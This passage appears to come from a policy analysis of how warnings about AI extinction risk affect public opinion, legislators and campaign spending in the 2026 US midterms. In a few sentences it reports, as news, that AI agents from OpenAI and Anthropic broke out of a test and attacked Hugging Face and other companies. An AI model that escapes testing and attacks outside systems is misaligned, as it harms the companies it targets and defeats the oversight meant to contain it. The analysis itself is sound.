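This method, known as maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so they can't rate every message as important. But it measures only how messages compare with one another, not how many people each one would persuade. It also relies on people to predict what would make them act. The study had no control group to show what people would have done without a message, and the paper mentions no preregistration.

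Because each theme had only three messages, one bad message can sharply lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message in which the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, so respondents picked its other messages as best and worst about equally often. Better messages on extinction might have scored higher too. Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

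All the authors work for organisations with an interest in the subject. Two are from the Seismic Foundation, and respondents to its earlier survey also ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI. The others are from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction look unimportant. But they had already argued that campaigns should focus on everyday harms, and they present the message test as confirmation of that strategy.

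Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to reject the message. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI, and the experiments on belief don't support this explanation well. In the studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by the Oxford student, people who read about extinction became more likely to believe in the danger. A simpler explanation is that people believe the warning but can't see what signing a petition would do about it.

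Jobs may have a similar problem. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children are therefore a safer choice for campaigners than the average scores suggest, and all three did consistently well.

However, a campaign about children may win a law that does nothing about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to mandatory safety tests, outside audits and liability for developers, which could also reduce larger dangers. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. A message test can't measure this risk, because it depends on what legislators write into the bill once the public is angry.

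### From a survey to a signature

People often tell pollsters they will do something and then don't do it. To check for this, Battiston and colleagues set up real petitions on Change.org. Survey participants could say whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition about automation and AI, and at the end they received a link to the one they had chosen.

Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The polling company did not let the researchers show the link immediately after the question, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Even so, the gap is a reason to distrust any message test that measures only what people say they will do.

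The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, although it had raised demand for government intervention. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which most resembles a safety campaign's message. These effects are on stated willingness, because the researchers couldn't link signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

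Nobody has published a comparable test of messages about extinction. Campaigners could test whether fear of extinction produces signatures by copying the design and giving each group its own petition link, to trace every signature to a message.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk.

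The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose by about 6 points. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. A third of respondents raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and 61% did not change it. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 statement, rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

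The design is much weaker than a randomised experiment. There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the talk's effect from the effect of answering the same questions twice or sitting among people who seemed to agree. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its initial median was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. About half of the audience did not complete both surveys. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk.

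The differences within the audience are more informative than the overall rise. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The two groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved more. But the groups are tiny, and respondents described their familiarity only after the event. A campaign could reasonably use the result to decide whom to invite, but not to estimate how many Americans a tour of such talks would persuade.

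Another weak design is to ask people directly whether a message has changed their minds. In *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's account of a pilot test, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk. Many people will say yes out of politeness, or because they think they should have learned something.

### Fitting the results together

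The studies seem to disagree about whether warnings of extinction work, largely because they measure different outcomes.

| Outcome | Main evidence | Result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Hoes and Gilardi; Hou and colleagues; Oxford dissertation | Warnings quickly raise it | People answered right after reading |
| Ranking of AI dangers | Trippenbach and colleagues | Jobs and children first, extinction last | No control group; three messages per theme |
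| Policy support | Oxford dissertation; Battiston and colleagues | Warnings raise support for a regulator and demand for intervention | Little support for particular economic policies |
| Action | Battiston and colleagues | 43% promise to sign and 3% do; a warning about jobs doesn't change willingness | No test of extinction messages |

Messages about extinction can rank last and still change beliefs. A woman who reads a warning might raise her estimate of the danger from 2% to 5%, yet say a message about her daughter's chatbot would be more likely to make her write to her senator. Advocates who cite the rise in belief and strategists who cite the ranking can therefore both be right. But none of these studies reports that a message raised AI's priority relative to issues such as health care.

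### One reading, with nobody answering back

Most participants in these experiments read one text once and answered straight away, whereas real campaigns repeat their message for months. Effects might build with repetition, as Hou and colleagues suggest for those too small to detect after one reading, or people might grow tired of the warning. Experiments also guarantee attention that advertisements rarely get. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test.

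Effects on opinion can also fade quickly. About two months after their experiment, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have noticed if the original 6.7-point increase had lasted in full, but could easily have missed one that had shrunk to 3 points. Between the two surveys, elections took place and Germany's government fell, so people had other news to think about. A campaign that depends on such effects would have to keep advertising until the vote it wants to influence.

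Opponents will advertise too. Hearing both sides may weaken a warning's effect, since the balanced statement raised demand for intervention by about 40% less than the pessimistic one did. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. An industry campaign could probably undo part of what a warning achieves. People who have thought little about an issue can move in either direction, as in the experiments on autonomous weapons, where a sentence about protecting troops changed many answers. The experiments have mostly tested warnings about extinction without competing messages.

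All the randomised tests also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that people found loss of control too abstract because nothing like it had happened to them. Campaigners can now point to agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company, which might make messages about losing control more persuasive. The attack might do little for messages about extinction, since nobody died in it.

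The communications firm Engagious included the Hugging Face attack in messages about AI risk that it tested in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in late July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which participants typically turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to the attack, and ending with future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this order won support for safety guardrails from all four groups. The tests had no randomly assigned comparison group, so they can't show that the order matters or that the attack made the warning more persuasive. Repeating the 2025 message test with the same 18 messages would be a cheap way to find out whether extinction still ranks last.

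## How legislators respond to warnings

Most participants in survey experiments are paid to read a message. Legislators can delete it, so campaigners first have to get a few minutes of attention from them or their aides. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a preregistered field experiment on what gets that attention. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States.

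Each office received one of six emails, which framed AI in terms of either technological competition or ethics. Within each frame, one email told a story, one offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control email gave only background on the think tank. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more information, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

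Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff considered the difference small enough to call the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of control offices had engaged, the other figures would be 6.4% and 6.7%. In both parties, emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition.

The result suggests that legislators listen to more than arguments about beating China, which should reassure advocates who thought otherwise. The experiment supports telling legislators stories about AI, but none of the six emails warned of catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether stories about extinction would work.

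A click is also much weaker evidence of support than a vote. The person who clicks may be an aide, or an opponent who wants to know what is coming. The emails invited legislators to learn about AI, not to support a bill, so nobody had to defy a party leader or a donor by clicking. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests that novelty helped, but by 2026 the subject was probably new to few offices.

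Public statements are harder to elicit than clicks, and researchers have measured them on other subjects. In a test by J. Taylor Scott and colleagues, state legislators who received outreach about COVID-19 published 67% more COVID-related posts with technical language, but 31% fewer about creating or spreading new knowledge. Outreach can apparently change what legislators say, though not always as its designers might hope.

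### What officials feared, and what they would support

Surveys can show the beliefs of officials who respond. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
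|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is almost certainly real, because with samples of this size chance would rarely change the overall figures by more than about six points. The cause of the rise is less clear. By the second wave, officials could have used ChatGPT or read the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and some answered after the extinction statement of 30 May. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

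Officials mostly feared harms that a city council might have to deal with. Across the two survey waves, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. Almost a quarter (24%) said they didn't know whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely. The most popular policies were stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers (76%), while 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

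In a survey of state legislators that began in December 2021, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about AI policy than about AI's dangers. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices, about 2% of those contacted. The social and ethical risks of AI were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, but 67% of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the comparison between parties is more useful than the percentages themselves.

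Jacobson and colleagues also followed several bills to their final votes, which gives a better idea of how framing works in a legislature. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents denied. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that the public should be able to see how the software reached its scores, whether or not it was biased. The bill passed unanimously.

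The new frame may have helped, but the sponsor also weakened the bill. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and the final version required only openness. We therefore can't tell from this case how many of the original opponents the new argument persuaded. Advocates who credit a frame with winning a vote should check whether the bill also changed.

These surveys did not include members of Congress, who would have to pass a national law. The April 2026 survey covered senior congressional staff, who are closer to such a vote, but its finding about AI and data centres was about what staff expected voters to care about, not what the staff or their bosses believed.

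### Inside a ControlAI briefing

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, relies on meetings with lawmakers instead of mass emails. It began in Britain with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work, emails parliamentarians she has never met, keeps writing until they reply, and ends each meeting by asking which colleague she should see next. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that many lawmakers valued the 45-minute briefing because their small staffs had no time to research AI. Around 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI.

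She opens by quoting the 2023 statement and handing over the list of people who signed it. If she opened with her own claim that AI poses an extinction risk, a parliamentarian who doesn't know her would reasonably ask her to prove it. She then explains that engineers don't write an AI system's abilities line by line and can't fully explain how it works. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. If someone suspects the chief executives of hype, she points to Hinton, Bengio and employees who gave up equity to speak out.

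The parliamentarian is then asked to sign a four-sentence statement. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, that specialised AI benefits the economy and public services, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI.

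Parliamentarians have signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would, according to García Martínez (2026) in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The drafting makes the statement easier to sign, because the word appears only in a report of what other people have said and the government had already promised the policy. The statement does not ask for a ban, so a signature is not evidence that a parliamentarian wants one. García Martínez says that conversations later moved on to prohibition and some MPs have since called for it.

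| By | Briefings or meetings | Signatories | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | – | About 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | More than 100 | – |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 | 125 | About 48.5% |

The May 2026 figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. The 48.5% covers only politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings were with such politicians, they would have produced about 78 signatures. More than a third of the 125 signatories therefore seem to have signed in some other way, for instance by email or after hearing from a colleague.

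The share of parliamentarians who signed after a ControlAI briefing rose from a third to nearly half within a year. The pitch may have improved, or parliamentarians may have felt safer signing once colleagues had. García Martínez noticed that recruitment became easier after about 40 or 50 had signed, because supporters began to make introductions. The rate could also have risen because ControlAI was meeting more receptive people, since those introduced by a friend are likely to be more open than those who answer a stranger's email. She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

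lgonza compares ControlAI's 125 signatures with the results of eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That ranking depends on whether members of the House of Lords are counted, since they make up about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster. Without them, ControlAI recruited roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 in about 12 months. ControlAI was therefore not clearly faster, though its result may still be more impressive because the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular cause.

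Most of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefs are backbenchers and peers, who can ask questions and table amendments but don't run departments. Over the same 16 months, lgonza counts at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

The campaign is newer in the United States. ControlAI says on its website that it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. lgonza reports that, after about nine months, it had briefed 18 members and the staff of more than 90 offices, and had no American signatories.

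### What a control group would need to be

All of these figures come from the campaign itself, and none includes a comparison with similar parliamentarians who weren't briefed. Counting how many other MPs signed wouldn't give a fair comparison, because those who accept a meeting are probably more interested in AI to begin with, and those who refuse may be more hostile. Researchers would need to choose the groups to compare before any MP accepts or refuses a meeting.

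ControlAI could test its briefings by drawing 400 parliamentarians at random from those it has not yet approached, inviting 200 to a briefing, and sending the other 200 only a short email asking them to sign. Suppose that 60 of the invited group came and 20 of them signed. The campaign would normally report that one in three signed, but the experiment should use 20 out of 200, or 10%, because the email group also includes people who would have refused a meeting. If two people in the email group signed, the invitation would have added nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. The email group could still receive briefings a year later, so the experiment would only delay some meetings.

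Conversation between colleagues is harder to deal with. García Martínez says that interest spreads from one parliamentarian to another. If briefed members persuaded unbriefed ones, the experiment would underestimate the effect of the briefings. Randomly assigning whole groups, such as all the members from one region, would reduce the problem but make the estimate less precise.

The experiment should also measure speeches, questions and votes, which matter more than whether legislators sign the campaign's own statement. Researchers could search the official record for speeches and questions about superintelligence, and later compare votes. They could also give a third group an equally long briefing on deepfakes or engineered pathogens, to test whether any effect comes from the word "extinction" or simply from receiving a 45-minute briefing.

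In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment of this kind with real politicians. He briefed about 75 members of a state legislature in the American South. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and drew four at random for each legislator, which let him compare how legislators treated bills they had been briefed on with how they treated the others.

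### Nine days in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. The Indian Express reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. His period ends in 2036, several years after Coxon's. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such judgements as a basis for policy.

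Members of Congress began responding within a day. On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said that Washington needed to wake up. On a television talk show, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had tried to suspend state AI laws a year earlier, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". By Friday dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

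The legislators agreed far less on what to do. Sanders wanted a pause and a ban. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill for a "kill switch". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee, which Lieu had also raised privately with Democratic leaders. As in the surveys of local and state officials, concern was more bipartisan than support for any remedy.

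A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Trump said on Thursday that he had no concerns about extinction. On Sunday the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people developing AI to write the rules, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies.

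On 16 September, ten House members, including three Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties asking them to "urgently advance legislation". According to Common Dreams, the members, led by Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, based their argument mainly on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They called such incidents "warning shots" and referred to critical infrastructure and national security.

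Johnson had little time to act even if he had wanted to. The House began the week with four sitting days left before a six-week recess, and he planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had not decided whether to create the select committee if his party won. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York, for example, called it "one of our top priorities in the next Congress".

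### The warnings, the break-ins or the election?

Coxon's post almost certainly explains the timing of the first statements, since members responded within hours or days and several referred to it. It explains less of what they proposed, because members used the warnings to promote ideas that they or their colleagues already had. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Six House members from both parties had proposed independent audits in July, and the Senate was already negotiating its own bill.

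The message was not new. The chief executives of three leading companies had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023, and ControlAI had been repeating the message to congressional staff for a year. Some members of Congress were also worried before the summer. At a House roundtable in April 2026, held before the attacks, the discussion "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). If the same claim had a much larger effect in September, the messenger, the circumstances or both must have changed. Coxon had made a sacrifice to speak, which makes him harder to dismiss as a salesman.

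The most obvious change was that AI agents had broken into real companies. The title of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes Congress's focus on AI to such attacks. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, complaining that the company's test had been reckless. He could have written that letter even if Coxon had never resigned. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' attacks by the end of July, more than five weeks before the rush of statements. That delay is evidence against the break-ins as the immediate cause, though less strong than it would be if Congress had not been on its August break for much of that time.

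The election gave Democrats a reason to speak, because they could blame the party in control. Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed" for doing nothing. But fewer than 1% of voters that month named AI or data centres as their most important issue, so a candidate had little to gain from the subject. Senators Kelly, Cruz, Gallego, Hawley and Sanders all featured in that month's response, and none of them was on the ballot in 2026. Reporters did not choose them at random, and they may have had party control or a future campaign in mind, but fear of losing a seat in November can't explain what they said.

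A researcher could test the electoral explanation properly by collecting every member's public statements from July to December. Retiring members and senators in mid-term were not up for election, so if they spoke about AI as often as colleagues in close contests, the election probably mattered little. The statements would also show how many members mentioned AI agents before 8 September, and whether statements became less frequent after 3 November.

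The effect of talk about extinction would be harder to isolate. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety requirements in the same week as Coxon's post, which let Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, say that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". A member of Congress who called for action might have been responding to the fear of extinction, the hacking of companies or the industry's apparent consent to regulation.

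Beyer's letter hints that politicians expect cyberattacks to attract more colleagues than researchers' warnings do. His own post mentioned both, but the joint letter relied mainly on the attack, which had already happened and which a Republican could treat as a matter of national security. Its signatories, however, were hardly new to the issue. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and two others, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, wrote the FRONTIER Act. This group might have signed a letter about extinction too.

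Legislators can also support a response without believing the warning. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still favoured a select committee, because its staff could learn about AI and "do that work for me".

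## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

A legislator who doubts every warning about AI may still worry about losing her seat. Donors can use that worry by paying to elect allies and defeat opponents, and counting on other legislators to notice. A super PAC that spends $10 million to defeat one senator might change how ten others vote without spending anything on their races.

AI donors took this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted unwelcome regulation, and gave money to potential allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Fairshake claimed the credit. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), crypto super PACs then spent $64 million to stop him returning in 2026, but he won. White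 argues that these groups' influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of them, so a public defeat weakens that influence as well as losing them a seat.

Donors who oppose regulation also need fewer allies in Congress than donors who support it. A bill must pass both chambers, usually with the support of 60 senators, and avoid a veto, so a determined minority can block it.

### Who paid, and for what

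Four networks did most of the spending on AI. The table draws on Gage's post-election guide.

| Network | Who is behind it | What it wants | How it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that preempts the states | Backs allies in both parties; attacks some opponents |
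| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm); Dario Amodei and other safety donors | Binding rules for frontier developers | Backs allies in both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; two unions of teachers and professors | To make the industry's money "politically toxic" | Mostly attacks candidates the industry supports |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | Attacks opponents |

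Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not pay for elections. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Public First's non-profit arm passed about $24 million to three super PACs. That money could have come from other donors, whom the non-profit does not have to name. But if Anthropic pays for the group's research and issue campaigns, that frees the other donors' money for elections.

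### Adding up the money

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Public trackers give lower totals because they count only independent expenditures. These are payments for ads and other messages that support or oppose a federal candidate without the candidate's involvement, and super PACs must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

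| Whose spending | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | over $63 million | The group's own total |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | Bloomberg's total |
| Leading the Future's main committee | $52.2 million | All payments to 14 October, including $47 million to other committees |
| Leading the Future network | $37.3 million | Independent expenditures, from White's tracker |
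| Tech Right groups | $27.9 million | Independent expenditures to 6 November, from Transformer's tracker |
| Safety and populist groups | $44.4 million | The same |

Transfers between committees are easy to count twice. Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, its arm for Democrats. If Think Big spent it all on advertisements, the two committees' accounts would show $40 million going out, but only $20 million would have bought advertising. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* makes this point about the $47 million and notes that the main committee reported no independent expenditures.

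The lower figure for the industry side looks incomplete. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*) and about $10 million on the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The total almost exactly matches the $37.3 million that White's newsletter, Citation Needed, gives for the network. If that figure is right, the safety and populist groups together spent more on federal races than Leading the Future did.

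Overheads and state races probably account for some of the gap between $37.3 million and $54 million. For example, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Public First's figure is harder to check because its non-profit arm doesn't have to publish what it spends. Even if the whole $44.4 million were Public First's, almost $19 million of its claimed total would be missing from the tracker.

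Super PACs' post-election reports were due at the FEC on 3 December. Early coverage focused on much larger donors and gave no final totals for the AI networks, so these figures may still change. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $2.5 million to Trump's super PAC late in the campaign. Musk's contributions were about four times the combined amount that Leading the Future and Public First say they spent or appear to have spent.

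### Why a high win rate proves little

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. The two networks chose very different races, so the gap is weak evidence that opposing regulation is the safer choice, though an industry lobbyist could present it that way.

Both networks could have won about as many races as they did even if campaign money had no effect. Suppose, using invented odds, that one network backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each had an even chance. It would expect about 43 wins out of 48. If the other backed 17 candidates with even chances, it would expect eight or nine wins.

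Fairshake's success rate depended heavily on its choice of races. The group advertised a rate of about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Supporting candidates who are already expected to win may earn their goodwill, but it doesn't show that a super PAC can change who wins.

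By Gage's count, Leading the Future chose to enter three competitive general-election races and lost all three: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Two other races complicate this count. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the network had supported in the primaries, held a closely fought seat against a Republican backed by Public First. When Bloomberg reported 41 wins, two races were still uncalled, including the Mississippi Senate race, where Leading the Future supported the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Democrats won that seat, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper.

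These losses don't show that industry money harms candidates. Leading the Future's allies put $4.8 million into South Carolina in the last weeks, as a safe Republican seat began to look vulnerable. Donors often send money to struggling candidates, so those who receive the most late money may lose more often even if the money helps them.

Of the nine general-election candidates Gage names as backed by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The network had supported Republicans to make AI safety a bipartisan cause. A bad year for Republicans is enough to explain their losses, so the losses don't show that conservative voters reject AI safety.

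The populists claimed the most impressive record, with all 11 of their targets defeated. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved only ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats. One national swing could have caused all nine Republican defeats, so they are weaker evidence of the groups' influence than nine independent results would be. Musk gave $100,000 or more in support of each of 40 candidates, and only two won. A group that named those 40 as its targets and spent nothing could have claimed 38 defeats.

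The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, is the most informative case because he was a Democratic congressman from California, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him and another $300,000 supporting the woman who beat him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The money may have made the difference, but this is only one race, and she might have won without it.

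### The defeat of Alex Bores

The industry's clearest success came in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher. Fortune (2026) gives a higher total of $27 million for the AI groups, probably because it includes smaller groups.

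Money can't have been the only thing that mattered, because Bores's side spent almost twice as much and still lost. Attributing his defeat to the $8 million spent against him would require evidence that he would have won without it, and he could have lost to Lasher anyway. Even so, the result seems easy to read as a warning to other legislators, since Bores wrote an AI law and the industry opposed his campaign.

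The industry also gained little in policy. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety himself, according to Stan, and no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. In his victory speech he told both camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. The industry helped to defeat one legislator who had written a state AI law, but two others, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. State legislators considering AI bills therefore have mixed evidence about the risk to their careers.

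Bores told The Intercept that the attacks had "served to elevate the issue of AI". They also caused trouble for their funders. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

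Leading the Future and Public First then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and AI systems. Leading the Future said that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence her approach to AI. Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits the fact that few voters know the candidates in a primary. Leading the Future could have spent more on close races, since it finished with just over $20 million unspent.

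The effect on legislators who were never attacked is the hardest to measure, because there is no record of the bills they were too afraid to introduce. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members to be more afraid of voters than of the super PACs. Researchers could compare how many AI bills state legislators sponsored before and after June 2026, separating those who planned to run for Congress from those who did not. If Bores's defeat scared legislators, sponsorship should have fallen more in the first group.

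### Advertisements about other things

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI, so voters often could not tell that it was involved. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also appeared to support Trump in some places and oppose him in others. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mostly promised to resist Trump and support liberal policies, according to the AP report in Fortune (2026).

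Advertising on issues other than AI makes sense if a super PAC wants to gain an ally in Congress. A candidate knows who paid for her advertisements, so the super PAC can use the message that wins most votes and discuss AI with her afterwards. But she may not take the positions it wants. After his victory McAdams called for federal "guardrails" and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose.

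Because so many advertisements concerned other subjects, the election results provide very little evidence about whether the extinction argument persuades voters. Votes for or against a Public First candidate who campaigned on a promise to fight Trump, for example, do not show what voters thought of warnings about superintelligence. Public First could have tested the argument by running advertisements about catastrophic risk in randomly chosen television markets and the same candidate's usual advertisements in others, then comparing the votes, but nobody seems to have done this.

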